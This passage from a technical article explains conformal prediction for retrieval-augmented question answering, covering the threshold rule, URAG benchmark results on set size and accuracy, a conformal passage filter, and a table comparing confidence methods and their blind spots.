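is high for options that the model considers unlikely. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and follows three steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and compute the score of the right option for each.
2. Sort these scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, keep every option with a score of at most q.

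With 99 questions and α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The system then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the options of a new question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all n + 1 questions could equally well have come in any order. The score of the new question's right option is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, if there are no ties. It is at most q exactly when it takes one of the first k places. Therefore

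P(the set contains the right option) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the probability is 90/100. Rounding k up can raise it above 1 − α, but by less than 1/(n + 1). Statisticians call this probability coverage, a different use of the word from the share of questions that a system answers.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model's sets will be large. The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could include the right option for every easy question and for only 60% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall.

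*URAG* compares retrieval methods by accuracy and the size of their sets, using Llama 3.1 8B for most of the methods. The benchmark covers eight question sets on subjects such as health, programming and mathematics. The table shows averages over the eight question sets.

| Retrieval method | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.89 |
| Ordinary RAG | 62.9% | 2.42 |
| Fusion, which combines results from several queries | 63.0% | 2.41 |
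| REPLUG, which processes each passage separately | 61.5% | 3.37 |
| FiD, which uses an older and smaller model | 31.3% | 3.61 |

Ordinary RAG did about as well as any of the more elaborate methods. REPLUG was nearly as accurate, but its sets were 39% larger. It averages the probabilities from separate passages, so when the passages favour different options, several options keep substantial probability. Two retrieval methods can therefore choose the right answer about equally often but differ greatly in how well their probabilities rule out the wrong ones.

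The averages hide large differences between subjects. On questions about a code repository, ordinary RAG raised accuracy from 21% to 76% and cut the average set size from 4.64 to 2.46. On health claims, it raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the sets stayed about the same size (2.62 and 2.65). FiD's sets for health claims always contained the right option, but apparently only because they included all three options.

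This version of conformal prediction needs a list of options. For questions without one, the researchers had the model Gemini write plausible wrong answers. A live system would need another way to produce candidates, and the guarantee would not help if they did not include the right answer.

### When right passages never reach the list

Geissler and colleagues used the same rule to filter passages before the model writes an answer. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the passage's retrieval score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set the threshold using passages from the right source document and chose α = 0.1, so the filter should keep about 90% of such passages.

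The rule limits only how many right passages the filter discards. It does not guarantee that 90% of the kept passages are right, although Geissler and colleagues' formula states the guarantee in that reversed form. If most retrieved passages are wrong and have high retrieval scores, most of the kept ones can be wrong too.

A second problem is that the retriever returned only ten passages per question. The researchers set the threshold without scores for right passages outside the top ten, so the guarantee does not cover them. For example, if the right passage reaches the top ten for 70% of questions, a filter that keeps 90% of those right passages delivers the right passage for only 63% of all questions.

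To detect this problem, the researchers measured how often the filter kept at least one passage. The rate should be near 90%, and it was between 89% and 98% for 10 of the 13 question sets. For the other three, the table shows the rate and the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged consistent before and after filtering.

| Question set | Questions with a kept passage | Consistent answers, unfiltered | Consistent answers, filtered |
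|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| eManual (product manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |

For TAT-QA, the filter removed every passage for 39% of the questions, so the model had to answer those without evidence. On the ten sets where the rate was close to 90% or higher, filtering changed the share of consistent answers by −0.2 to +6.5 percentage points. An operator can measure the rate before switching the filter on, and a rate far below 90% is a reason not to use it. But a rate near 90% does not prove the filter works, because the kept passages may be wrong.

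### Requirements and blind spots

Combining methods helps most when they miss different errors. For example, a faithfulness checker can catch answers that the model gives from memory without support from the retrieved documents, which perplexity may miss.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence score | How strongly the model favours its answer, or the kind of quality its training labels describe | Token probabilities, attention weights or hidden states; labelled answers for trained versions | Errors the model makes confidently |
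| Faithfulness checker | Support for the answer in the passages | The passages and a second model | False statements in the passages |
| Judge with a reference answer | Correctness | A reference answer and a second model | Errors on live questions, which have no reference |
| Sufficiency test | Whether the passages contain enough evidence | The passages and a second model, usually with labelled examples | Complete but false evidence; misreadings, if the test does not include the answer |
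| Agreement across altered runs | Stability of the answer | Several more searches and answers | Errors that every run repeats |
| Conformal answer sets | Which options remain plausible at a chosen error rate | A list of options and labelled questions similar to the new ones | Right answers missing from the list; changes in the type of question |
| Conformal passage filter | Whether a passage scores as high as known right passages | Retrieval scores and labelled passages | Right passages that the retriever did not return; wrong passages with high scores |
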